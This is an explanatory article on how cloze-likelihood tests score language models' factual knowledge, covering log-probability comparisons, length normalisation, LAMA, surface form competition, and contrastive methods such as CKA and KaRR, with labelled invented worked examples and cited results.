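# Cloze-likelihood tests for factual knowledge in language models

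## How a fill-in-the-blank test is scored by probability

A cloze-likelihood test checks whether a language model has learned a particular fact. The tester gives the model a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Australia is ___", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the true completion, Canberra, and a false but plausible one, Sydney. The model passes the item if Canberra has the higher probability. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so nobody has to grade one, and the test works even on a base model, which is trained only to predict text and may respond to a question with more questions.

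The tester needs to see the model's probabilities, which many commercial services hide, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) complain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Researchers therefore mostly use models with public weights for this kind of work. The mathematics benchmark *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), for example, ranks answers by probability for open models and uses written answers for closed ones.

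Wilson L. Taylor coined the word "cloze" in 1953 from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to see a broken circle as a whole one. He used it for a readability test in which the examiner deletes words from a passage mechanically and counts how many of them readers can restore. He distinguished this from the ordinary sentence-completion exam, in which the examiner chooses which words to delete in order to test "specific and more or less independent points of information" (quoted in Matuschak's notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure"). By Taylor's standard, the fact tests that researchers now run on language models are sentence-completion exams rather than cloze tests.

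### From a fact to a number

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The older models compared in *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens each. Common words usually get their own token, while rarer names are split into several. Given some text, the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. To generate text, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A cloze-likelihood test uses the probabilities without having the model pick a token.

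The facts usually come from a database such as Wikidata, which stores them as triples (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, describe how these triples are usually turned into prompts. The tester writes one template per relation, such as "The capital of [s] is [o]", then fills in the subject and leaves the object blank. The triple (Australia, capital, Canberra) becomes the cloze prompt "The capital of Australia is ___", and the same template works for every other country in the database.

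Now some invented numbers. Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.30 and Sydney 0.15. Testers work with natural logarithms, so these become log-probabilities of −1.20 and −1.90. The relative score is the first minus the second:

ln 0.30 − ln 0.15 = ln (0.30 / 0.15) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

A gap above zero means that the model assigns a higher probability to the true completion than to the false one, and a gap of 0.69 means that the probability is twice as high. Some researchers flip the sign of the log-probabilities and call them "surprisals". In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) proposes that the size of the gap might also measure the model's confidence, but leaves that as an open empirical question.

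This assumed that each city is a single token. If the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits Canberra into "Can" and "berra", no single entry in the distribution gives the probability of the whole word. The chain rule of probability supplies it. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second token given the first, and so on; in logarithms the product becomes a sum. For a prompt x and a completion y with m tokens,

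log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.32 to "Can" and 0.94 to "berra" after "Can", the product is again about 0.30. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used evaluation library, describe the computation. The program appends the completion to the prompt and runs the model once, which yields a probability distribution over the next token at every position. It then adds up the log-probabilities of the completion's tokens, leaving out those of the prompt.

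Multiplying token probabilities can favor a word that forms the start of another word. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) give the example of "carpet" split into "car" and "pet". The probability of "pet" after "car" can't exceed 1, so "carpet" can never score above "car". A fact test would have the same problem if a tokenizer split "Nigeria" into "Niger" and "ia". "Niger" would always score at least as high as "Nigeria", whatever the model had learned about West Africa. Counting the probability of the space after the word as part of the word's probability fixes this.

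### Long answers against short ones

Each extra token multiplies a completion's probability by another number below 1, so the summed log-probability tends to favour short completions. The common remedy is length normalisation, which divides that sum by the number of tokens and can change which completion scores higher. In the following invented example, the true answer has two tokens and the false one has one.

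| Completion | Token probabilities | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.10, 0.90 | −2.41 | −1.20 |
| Alternative | 0.12 | −2.12 | −2.12 |

On the sum the model fails the item, and on the mean it passes comfortably.

The mean isn't simply fairer than the sum, because an easily predicted token can raise an answer's score. Here the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.09 and the alternative 0.12, but the true answer passes on the mean because its second token has a probability of 0.90. The second half of a name is often nearly certain once the first half is given, and that certainty has little to do with the fact. The sum is biased towards short answers, but unlike the mean, it is the model's actual log-probability for the completion.

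One way around the dilemma is to analyse items whose answers differ in token count separately from items whose answers have the same count. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, did this in a test of grammar rather than facts. For the models they used, "admires" takes two tokens and "admire" one. They scored by the sum and analysed such verbs separately from verbs whose two forms both take a single token. Early in training, the models preferred the shorter plural form, as a length bias would predict. They also preferred the plural when both forms had one token, probably because it is more frequent in the training text. Without the separate analysis, the whole preference could easily have been attributed to length.

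Frequency is a problem for facts too. To correct for it, the tester takes the completion's log-probability after the question and, instead of dividing by length, subtracts its log-probability without the question, for instance after the bare word "Answer:". The result is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the prompt raised the completion's probability. Suppose (invented numbers again) that a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.20 and Canberra 0.15, and that Sydney is four times as probable as Canberra after the bare word. The model fails on the raw relative score, which is ln 0.75, or −0.29, but passes on the corrected one, which is ln 3, or about 1.10. I wouldn't call either the true score, because the corrected score isolates what the prompt contributed, while the raw score tracks which city the model would more often write.

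There is no single agreed rule for normalising scores. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, compared four ways of normalising on 15 models and prescribed different ones for different datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, dividing by the number of characters helped some models slightly, but only by accident, because "yes" is one letter longer than "no". Choices like this can change which model looks best. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian models under two setups and found that the rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (1 means the same order, −1 the opposite one). The setups differed in five ways, including normalisation, so the reversal can't be attributed to normalisation alone.

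### Three readings of one distribution

The comparison of two completions described so far gives a relative score, which requires only the probabilities of the true completion and an alternative. The same distribution also gives an absolute score, which is the probability of the true completion alone (0.30 for Canberra). The LAMA benchmark uses a third measure, the rank of the true completion by probability among all the words in the vocabulary.

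The absolute and relative scores can disagree widely. Suppose a second model gives Canberra 0.02 and Sydney 0.01, and spreads most of the rest over words such as "a", "the" and "home". Its absolute score is fifteen times lower than the first model's, and Canberra may have dropped out of the top ten, yet the relative score is still ln 2. The lower absolute score doesn't necessarily reflect less knowledge about Australia. "The capital of Australia is a planned city" is true and natural, and every continuation of that sort takes probability away from Canberra. So do other surface forms of the same answer, as when "UK" and "Britain" split the probability between them. The main reason to use the relative score is that it cancels anything that lowers the probability of both completions by the same factor.

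A fixed threshold on the absolute score is also unreliable because a completion that most people find obvious can still score low. Psychologists define a word's cloze probability as the share of people who write it in the gap. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared human responses to 3,085 English sentences, with at least 100 responses each, with predictions from Pythia, a family of small open models. Words that three people in four had written got a probability of only about 0.25 from the 2.8-billion-parameter version, which matched the human responses best. The study used everyday sentences and modest models, so this figure won't apply to current systems.

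Each person normally gives one response, so a human cloze probability of 0.30 for Canberra would mean that 30 people in 100 wrote it, and a word that nobody wrote gets zero. A model's 0.30 comes from a single computation that gives every word in the vocabulary a probability above zero.

Qian and colleagues found the absolute score to be the most informative measure for following a model through training. It did better in 93% of its comparisons with other measures among models with 2 billion parameters, and in 63% among models with 7 billion or more. A pass-or-fail score stays flat until the true answer becomes more probable than the alternatives, whereas the absolute score shows the probability rising before that point. But this finding is about tracking progress, and it doesn't establish what probability would count as knowing a fact.

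The model scores "Canberra" and "Sydney" in separate runs, and the tester then subtracts one score from the other to get the relative score. The tester also chooses the alternative, and a less plausible one than Sydney would have produced a higher relative score from the same model.

### Scoring the completion or the whole sentence

The tester must also decide which words to count. When the gap is at the end, the relative score is the same whether the sum covers the completion or the whole sentence, because both sentences share the words before the gap and their log-probabilities cancel. This isn't true when the gap is at the front. In "___ is the capital of Australia", the whole-sentence score includes the probability of opening a sentence with the city's name. Suppose, as another invented example, that a model is ten times as likely to open a sentence with "Sydney" as with "Canberra", and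 that "is the capital of Australia" is six times as probable after "Canberra". For the whole sentence, Canberra's score minus Sydney's is ln 0.6, or −0.51, so Sydney scores higher. For the remaining words alone, the difference is ln 6, or 1.79, so Canberra scores higher.

*A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018) compared full and partial scoring on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the program replaces "it" with each noun in turn. Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence, while partial scoring uses only the probability of the words after the inserted noun. Partial scoring corrected more than 62% of the mistakes that full scoring made with one model, and it did better overall with all ten models tested. Much of the error in full scoring came from the probability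 of the inserted noun itself.

A fact test can't fully avoid this problem, because when the gap is at the end, only the completion can be scored. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) says that such a score conflates how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary language. Katz raises a similar doubt about "The capital of France is", where Paris may beat Tokyo because the model has learned which city is the capital, or only because Paris appears more often at the end of such statements. Both explanations predict a positive relative score, so a higher score for the true completion doesn't by itself show that the model knows the fact.

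## LAMA: ranking the true answer against the whole vocabulary

LAMA (for "LAnguage Model Analysis"), the best-known early test of this kind, compares the true answer with every other word at once, so the tester doesn't have to pick an alternative. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) to find out whether a language model could serve as a database of facts. They turn facts into sentences with one word missing and say a model knows a fact if it predicts the missing word.

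The largest of LAMA's four sources is T-REx, a collection of Wikidata triples, from which the team took 41 relations and at most 1,000 facts for each. Google-RE adds people's birth dates, birthplaces and places of death from Wikipedia. For these two sources, the team wrote one template per relation by hand. ConceptNet adds common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly". The team also rewrote 305 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, as statements, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

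Google trained BERT, the model that did best, to restore words hidden at random positions in a text rather than to continue it from left to right. BERT therefore uses the words on both sides of a gap, which can be anywhere in the sentence, as in "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position". Each gap holds one token, so Petroni and colleagues kept only facts whose object is a single token. They argued that longer answers would introduce extra settings, such as length normalisation, that would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure.

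To score an item, the program sorts the vocabulary by probability and records the true word's rank. Precision at k, or P@k, is the share of facts whose true word is among the first k, calculated for each relation and then averaged over the relations. A larger vocabulary makes the test harder because more words can rank above the true one. The models' vocabularies ranged from about 30,000 tokens to about 800,000, so the study ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models shared.

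| Facts | P@1 of BERT-large (%) | P@1 of always giving the relation's most frequent answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx, all relations | 32.3 | 22.0 |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 74.5 | 1.8 |
| T-REx, many-to-many relations | 24.3 | 22.0 |
| Google-RE | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| ConceptNet | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | – |

On T-REx, BERT-large (the larger of two versions, with 340 million parameters) also had the true word in its top ten for about 60% of the facts, which was impressive at the time. Petroni and colleagues also tested a fact-extraction program. They gave it the Wikipedia sentences that stated the T-REx facts and helped it match the names, and it scored 33.8%.

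The right-hand column shows the scores of a rule that ignores the subject. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large did only about two points better than this rule. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", where answers rarely recur, the rule is nearly useless, and BERT-large got three facts in four right. Petroni and colleagues warned that even good scores might not come from understanding the training text, since BERT could have learned which objects tend to appear near which subjects.

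### The same facts in better sentences

For some relations, Petroni and colleagues found templates that worked better than their own and others that worked worse. They concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise that bound by changing only the prompts.

Some new prompts came from Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, keeping only the words that link them. Others were paraphrases made by translating existing prompts into German and back. A separate set of facts was used to pick the best prompt for each relation, or to learn weights for combining several. On T-REx, the best single prompts raised BERT-base, the smaller version, from 31.1% to 34.1%, and the best combination raised it to 39.6%. BERT-large rose from 32.3% to 39.4% with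 single prompts and to 43.9% with the combination.

Changing one word in the template about football positions, from "plays in" to "plays at", raised accuracy on that relation by 23 percentage points. Replacing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to ___" raised it by 60 points on the religion relation. If a fact counts as known whenever any prompt retrieves it, BERT-large reaches 56.1%, though with dozens of attempts per fact, some of those hits must be luck.

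One of their examples shows that the true answer's rank can change even when its probability barely does. After "DirectX is developed by", BERT gave Intel a probability of 0.35 and Microsoft, the true answer, 0.11. After "DirectX is created by", Microsoft still had 0.11, but Intel had dropped to 0.10. Under LAMA, BERT would fail the first item and pass the second.

Calling the score a "lower bound" is also slightly too strong, because a lucky guess raises it as much as a stored fact does. More than half of the true answers for "native language" are French, for example, so a model that always answered "French" would get most of those items right. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a stricter average that gives each distinct answer the same weight. On this measure, always choosing the most frequent answer scores 2.2% instead of 22.0%, while BERT-large with the original prompts drops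 only from 32.3% to 25.7%, so most of its score can't come from simply guessing the most common answer. It could still be guessing from other cues, such as the sound of a name.

### What else moves the probability

Some questions have several correct answers. *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models* (Dong, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Germany's neighbours, where the expected answer was the Czech Republic and the model's top three were France, Russia and Austria. Germany has nine neighbours, so a model that divided its probability equally among them could give each at most 0.11. LAMA removes other correct objects from the ranking if the database lists them. That would remove France and Austria, but not Russia, and it would not raise the probability of the Czech Republic.

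Limiting the gap to one token largely rules out continuations that don't give an answer, such as "a planned city", but it doesn't rule out answers to a different question. For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___", the expected answer was "Philippines", but BERT-large's top five predictions included "February" and "December", which answer when the show was created rather than where.

Common words have an advantage in any sentence. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (*Calibrate Before Use*, 2021) ran LAMA on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large model, and found that it often predicted common names such as "America" when the true answer was a rare one. Adding solved examples to the prompt, the usual way to show a model what sort of answer is wanted, also skewed the predictions. With four examples, half of the predictions of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 repeated one of the example answers, when only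 about a quarter should have.

BERT-large missed the item on Pope Clement VII's position because it split probability between two spellings of the correct answer, which LAMA lists as "pope". The model assigned 0.091 to "cardinal", 0.082 to "Pope" and 0.074 to "pope". Together, the two spellings had a probability of 0.156 and would have ranked first.

A model's score can also depend on whether it answers with a name at all. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked a range of open models factual questions and allowed "unsure" as a reply. On the most popular entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 2 70B got 16.0% right and the newer Llama 3 70B only 11.2%. When the researchers blocked the tokens for "unsure", the scores rose to 18.3% for Llama 2 and 23.0% for Llama 3. They also looked further down the ranking, much as P@k does. For the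 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the true answer came first in 17.2% of cases and was among the first five tokens in 57.9%. The second figure is surely too generous, because any token that shares three consecutive letters with the answer counts as a match, so "ing" would count for "Washington".

### No threshold fits

The example predictions that Petroni and colleagues print for BERT-large give another reason to distrust a fixed threshold on the absolute score. The model's top answer for the maker of the iPod Touch is "Apple", with a score of 0.20, and its top answer for what sodium sulfide consists of is "water", with 0.30. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct answer about the iPod would also accept the wrong one about sodium sulfide. Correct answers can also score much lower. As countries with which Kenya maintains diplomatic relations, "India" gets 0.05 and "Uganda" gets 0.04, and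 both are correct.

A threshold doesn't carry over from one prompt or model to another either. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, gave multiple-choice questions to six models and added up the probability each model assigned to the listed options. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, this total was about zero when the prompt contained neither the question nor the options. Showing the options alone raised it to 67% on average. Showing the question as well added only about 3 points to the total but about 12 points to accuracy. So the total depended mostly on whether the model had seen what an answer should look like, and the question mainly moved probability between options.

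The correlation between accuracy and the total probability on the options changed sign between models. For FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, the prompts that put more probability on the options also gave higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 1.00 on MMLU. For OPT 30B, a base model, the correlation was −0.84, and accuracy was highest when the options got the least probability.

### Surface form competition

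*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem with the two popes its name. The paper looks at multiple-choice questions, where the tester scores each option separately and takes the most probable one. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may well put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is right but isn't on the list, and then "puddle" can score higher than "whirlpool bath".

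The problem is worst for rare wordings of the true answer. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.". Even when the true answer is compared with a named alternative, the result depends on how the tester words the true answer.

Their correction is a version of the pointwise mutual information:

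corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt matters. Subtracting the log-probability of the answer with no context at all worked badly, because the estimates varied wildly; the models had no training in judging isolated scraps of text. Holtzman and colleagues therefore kept the tail end of the question, such as "because" or "? the answer is:", so that the model at least has a hint of what kind of text should follow. With invented numbers, the North American question might look like this:

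| Completion | Probability after the question | Probability after the neutral prompt | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. of A. | 0.001 | 0.00001 | ln 100 ≈ 4.61 |
| Canada | 0.02 | 0.001 | ln 20 ≈ 3.00 |

The raw probability of "Canada" is 20 times that of the true answer, "U.S. of A." But the question multiplies the probability of "Canada" by only 20 and that of "U.S. of A." by 100, so the true answer's corrected score is 1.61 higher.

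Holtzman and colleagues tested the corrected score on 16 sets of questions with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It was the best method, or tied for best, on 62% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%.

The researchers also tried to show that competing surface forms were the cause. A typical item in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, asks whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". They reversed such items so that the model scored the same words, "the bar closed", once after "It was crowded so" and once after "It was 3 AM so". Because only one string is scored, no other surface form competes with it. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made a correct answer about 55 times less probable in the original order (a log-probability of roughly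 −20 instead of −16), but made almost no difference in the reversed order.

Holtzman and colleagues took the results as evidence that surface form competition was the main reason raw probabilities did worse, but their accuracy figures are less clear. If competition was the main problem, raw probabilities should have done better on the reversed items, but they did so for only four of the eight models. One model scored the same and three scored worse, including the largest, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Awkward wording in the reversed items may explain some of this, but the correction probably helps in other ways too, mainly by removing the advantage of common words.

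### When the correction helps and when it harms

The correction can also be too strong. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it lowered the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many of the right answers are stock phrases, which the correction penalizes because they are probable even without the question. A fact test in which most true answers are famous names could have the same problem.

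According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, the correction replaces competition between wordings of an answer with competition between questions. The answer with the highest corrected score is the one that makes the question most probable. An answer that fits many questions gets an artificially low score because its probability is divided among them.

They also worked out that competition between surface forms can change the outcome only if the probability left over for everything else is at least as large as the gap between the top two options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Only 0.10 is left over, and even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45. For instruction-tuned models that saw the options and two solved examples, the competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers.

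In Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments, the correction always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't show the options, but usually lowered it for the strongest instruction-tuned models when the prompt did. The first result is the relevant one here because a cloze prompt doesn't show the options, but it is based on just three multiple-choice datasets and six models from 2022 or earlier. They also report that GPT-3's developers had earlier tested a similar correction, using the bare prompt "Answer:", and found that it helped on only 5 of 17 datasets.

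For facts, Zhao and colleagues have a more natural neutral prompt, which keeps the template and replaces the subject, as in "N/A was born in". The probability of "America" after this prompt is a better baseline than its probability after "Answer:", because it reflects how probable "America" is as anybody's birthplace. But a placeholder isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when "N/A" replaced both the question and the answer in a task about whether one follows from the other, the model was biased towards yes, possibly because the two strings were identical.

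### Comparing with one wrong answer

Later fact tests have mostly changed the question instead of correcting the score. For example, *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) counts a fact as known if the model gives the true statement a higher probability than false versions that substitute other objects of the same type.

Comparing the true answer with a false one solves several of LAMA's problems. If the tester compares the Czech Republic with Portugal as a neighbour of Germany, the probability that goes to France and Austria no longer matters. Neither does the probability that goes to "unsure" or "a planned city", as long as these take the same proportion from both completions. If the tester picks Russia instead of Portugal, the model in Dong and colleagues' example fails because of a wrong answer, not because of another right one.

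Spelling remains a problem. For Clement VII, comparing "pope" with "cardinal" (a post he held before his election) still gives a relative score of −0.2. Adding the probabilities of "Pope" and "pope" would raise the score to about +0.5, but testers can include only the forms they think of, and Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a complete list is rarely available. Word frequency also remains a problem. Zhao and colleagues mention a preference for "United States" over "Saint Lucia", which could make a model fail a question about Saint Lucia despite knowing the answer, or pass one about the United States without knowing it. Choosing an alternative about as common as the true answer reduces this effect. Dong and colleagues avoid comparing words of different frequency by scoring the same word after a true and a false version of the sentence.

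## Contrastive Knowledge Assessment: what to hold fixed and what to change

To turn a true sentence into a false one, a tester can change the subject, the relation or the object of the fact triple. Dong and colleagues change the relation. For example, they compare the probability of "Hindu" after "Adi Shankara is affiliated with the ___ religion" with its probability after a sentence that gives Adi Shankara some other relation to a religion. They call this Contrastive Knowledge Assessment, or CKA, and the score for a triple (s, r, o) is

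CKA = [P(o | s, r) + α] / [average of P(o | s, r′) over several wrong relations r′ + α]

A score above 1 means the object is more probable after the true relation than it is, on average, after the wrong ones. Dong and colleagues count any fact that scores below 1 as false knowledge.

The smoothing constant α keeps the ratio from becoming huge when both probabilities are tiny. If they are 0.0004 and 0.0001, the plain ratio is 4, but with α at 0.001 it is only 1.27. Smoothing pulls every score towards 1 but never across it, so it doesn't change which facts pass.

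### Changing the relation

Dong and colleagues used LAMA's templates for the true sentences. They also wrote three wrong templates by hand for each relation, meant to contradict the true one but take the same kind of answer. For example, "is the subclass of" became "is the parent class of". They tested two sizes of T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, on facts from T-REx.

| Model | False rate on 100 facts | False rate on 1,000 facts |
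|---|---|---|
| T5-base (220 million parameters) | 48.1% | 51.3% |
| T5-large (770 million parameters) | 46.2% | 45.0% |

The false rate of 48% doesn't really support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the models store nearly half of the facts incorrectly. If changing the relation only moved a model's probabilities at random, the scores would fall on both sides of 1, and the false rate would be around half. One would therefore expect a rate of roughly 48% from a model that had learned none of these facts, or from one that had learned them but responded to "against" in much the same way as to "affiliated with", even though neither model would have stored anything false.

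The method fixes the problem with Germany's neighbours. The Czech Republic, which failed under LAMA's ranking, has a CKA score of 4.45, since the model gives it a much higher probability after "shares border with" than after the wrong relations. For the religion of Adi Shankara, an Indian religious philosopher, the model's top answer is "Hindu", so the fact passes under LAMA, but its CKA score is only 0.98. "Hindu" is also the top answer after "Adi Shankara is against the ___ religion", so his name alone seems to be enough for the model to predict it. That is a good reason not to credit the model with the fact, but "false knowledge" is a strange label for a score of 0.98, which means that "Hindu" is about as probable after the true relation as after the wrong ones.

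The score also depends heavily on the wrong templates. For native languages, the average score over 1,000 facts was 13.92, which Dong and colleagues say is too high. Two of their three wrong templates were "[X] have learned [Y]" and "[X] is teaching [Y]". A person can learn or teach many languages, so the probability is spread across them, and the true template easily gives the correct language a higher probability. The wrong templates can also produce true sentences, because plenty of people teach their native language.

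A follow-up by some of the same researchers adds a second comparison. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, calculate two ratios:

relation ratio = P(o | s, r) / P(o | s)

subject ratio = P(o | s, r) / P(o | r)

The first divides by the object's average probability over many relations ("Shakespeare married a ___"), and the second by its average over many subjects ("Dante worked as a ___"). The final score, KaRR, is the geometric mean of the two. The calculation also adds up the probabilities of different surface forms, such as "playwright" and "dramatist".

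A fact counts as known if its KaRR score exceeds 22. The researchers chose this threshold so that the share of known facts for one model, GPT2-XL, matched human judgments. Under this rule, 3.2% of the facts count as known for T5-large, compared with about 54% under CKA. The two tests used different samples from T-REx, but KaRR's stricter threshold probably explains much of the gap. The highest share under KaRR among the 20 models was 23.1%, for the 175-billion-parameter OPT.

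The researchers also tested KaRR on false facts, which they made by replacing the true objects with wrong ones that GPT2-XL tends to produce after the template whatever the subject. KaRR accepted 1.9% of these, while a LAMA-style test, which looks for the answer among the model's top ten predictions, accepted 64.3%. On 410 facts, KaRR's rank correlation with human ratings of GPT2-XL's knowledge was 0.43, which is only moderate but higher than the 0.17 for the top-one version of LAMA.

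### Changing the object

Dong and colleagues changed the relation partly for convenience, because there are far fewer relations than entities. They mention that a tester could replace another part instead, and for a small check they had annotators write 50 facts with false objects. Schott, Furman and Bhat (2023), in *Polyglot or Not?*, made this the main test. They kept the name CKA, but their score is a different one:

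score = P(o | s, r) / average of P(o′ | s, r) over wrong objects o′

Here the prompt stays the same and the completion changes. With a single wrong object, the logarithm of the ratio between the correct object's probability and the wrong object's is the relative score described earlier for Canberra and Sydney. Two papers that both report "CKA" can therefore measure quite different things, depending on whether they change the prompt or the completion.

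Whether a test changes the relation or the entity can affect the result. To test a method for repairing wrong facts, Dong and colleagues also measured T5-base's perplexity, which is lower when a text is more probable, on true sentences and on versions with a false entity of the same type. Before any repair, perplexity was 87 for the true sentences and 219 for the false ones. So on average the model gave clearly higher probability to the true entities, even though the relation test had marked about half of the facts as false.

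Schott and colleagues combined Dong and colleagues' facts with another dataset. They removed some items, including 3,088 whose prompts already contained the answer, such as "Porsche Panamera is developed by". This left 26,254 facts in English, which they machine-translated into 19 other languages, for a total of 303,000 items. They tested 24 models in English and five in all 20 languages.

| Model | Average over 20 languages | English |
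|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Multilingual BERT | 62.0% | 71.8% |
| BLOOM-7B | 57.7% | 76.2% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 56.0% | 61.6% |
| mT5-XL | 52.5% | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model family, scored well above that, and its 65-billion-parameter version had the best English score, 89.6%. The 33-billion version scored lowest in the four languages written in Cyrillic, including 69.7% in Russian and 60.0% in Serbian.

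Some of that gap may come from the test. It scores only the first token of each answer, and a tokenizer built mainly for the Latin alphabet may cut Cyrillic words into shorter pieces, which would leave less of the answer in the first token. The facts tested also differ between languages, because the blank had to come at the end of the sentence and grammar doesn't always allow that, so Russian has only 3,289 items. Schott and colleagues report that comparisons on shared facts ranked the languages in largely the same order, so the different samples probably aren't the main explanation.

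In this version of the test, a subject's associations can still affect the result, as one of LLaMA's mistakes shows. After "Cape Monaco is a part of the continent of", the model gave "Europe" a higher probability than the correct "Antarctica". The cape has a European name, and its Wikipedia page mentions many European people and places. LLaMA did worse on Antarctic places in general, getting 80.7% right, compared with 93.3% for Asian places.

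### Changing the words before the claim

A third design keeps the whole claim, object included, and changes what comes before it. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, put a statement after "The following statement is factually true:" and then after "The following statement is factually false:". They compare how probable the statement is in each case:

evidence = log P(claim | "true" prefix) − log P(claim | "false" prefix)

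They divide this by the number of tokens and average it over five pairs of prefixes with slightly different wordings. Bayes' rule then gives a way to turn the evidence into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(evidence + prior))

The prior is the log odds that a statement is true before anyone looks at it. It is zero if half of the statements are true.

In an invented example, a seven-token claim has a log-probability of −9.0 after the "true" prefix and −10.4 after the "false" one. The difference is 1.4, which gives a confidence of 0.80. Dividing the difference by the seven tokens gives 0.2, which lowers the confidence to 0.55. Length normalisation pushes the confidence towards one half, and the result is no longer strictly the probability given by Bayes' rule.

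The main argument for the design is that errors cancel. A rare name might lower the log-probability of a claim by 5 after either prefix, and the subtraction removes the whole 5. Srey and colleagues turn this into a bound. Take the error in each of the two log-probabilities, and suppose that both errors have the same average, the same standard deviation d and a correlation ρ with each other. If the prior is also right, then

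calibration error ≤ d / (2√2) × √(1 − ρ)

For d = 1, the bound is 0.35 if the two errors are unrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. A high correlation is plausible because the same model scores the same words twice, but the researchers do not settle whether the errors are highly correlated in practice.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a possible reason why the prefix would affect a model that only predicts text. It proposes that false statements tend to appear together, so a model predicts better if it tracks whether a text is reliable. In a set of news articles, two mentions of events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This support is indirect, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is wrong.

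Srey and colleagues tested 48,680 short statements, the same 6,085 in each of eight languages, on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They used 12 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They measured calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy. If there were no gap, about 70% of the statements with a confidence of about 0.7 would be true. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

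| Language | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.778 |
| German | 0.121 | 0.708 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.601 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.581 |
| Average of all eight | 0.115 | 0.689 |

The average calibration error was the lowest of the ten methods in the comparison, but the calibration is best in the languages where the method can barely tell true from false. A model on which the prefixes had no effect would give every statement a confidence of 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated on a set in which half of the statements are true but would not distinguish them from the false ones. The Hindi results are close to this. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 or 0), is 0.248, and always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. In the six other languages, a simpler method based on the probability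 of the text had a lower calibration error.

The method told true statements from false ones about as well as asking the model whether the statement is true and comparing its probabilities for "True" and "False", which had an average AUROC of 0.694. The contrast helped, since the log-probability after the "true" prefix alone reached only 0.631. But in English, the plain log-probability of the statement, with no prefix, already reached 0.725, so most of the method's performance there was available without it.

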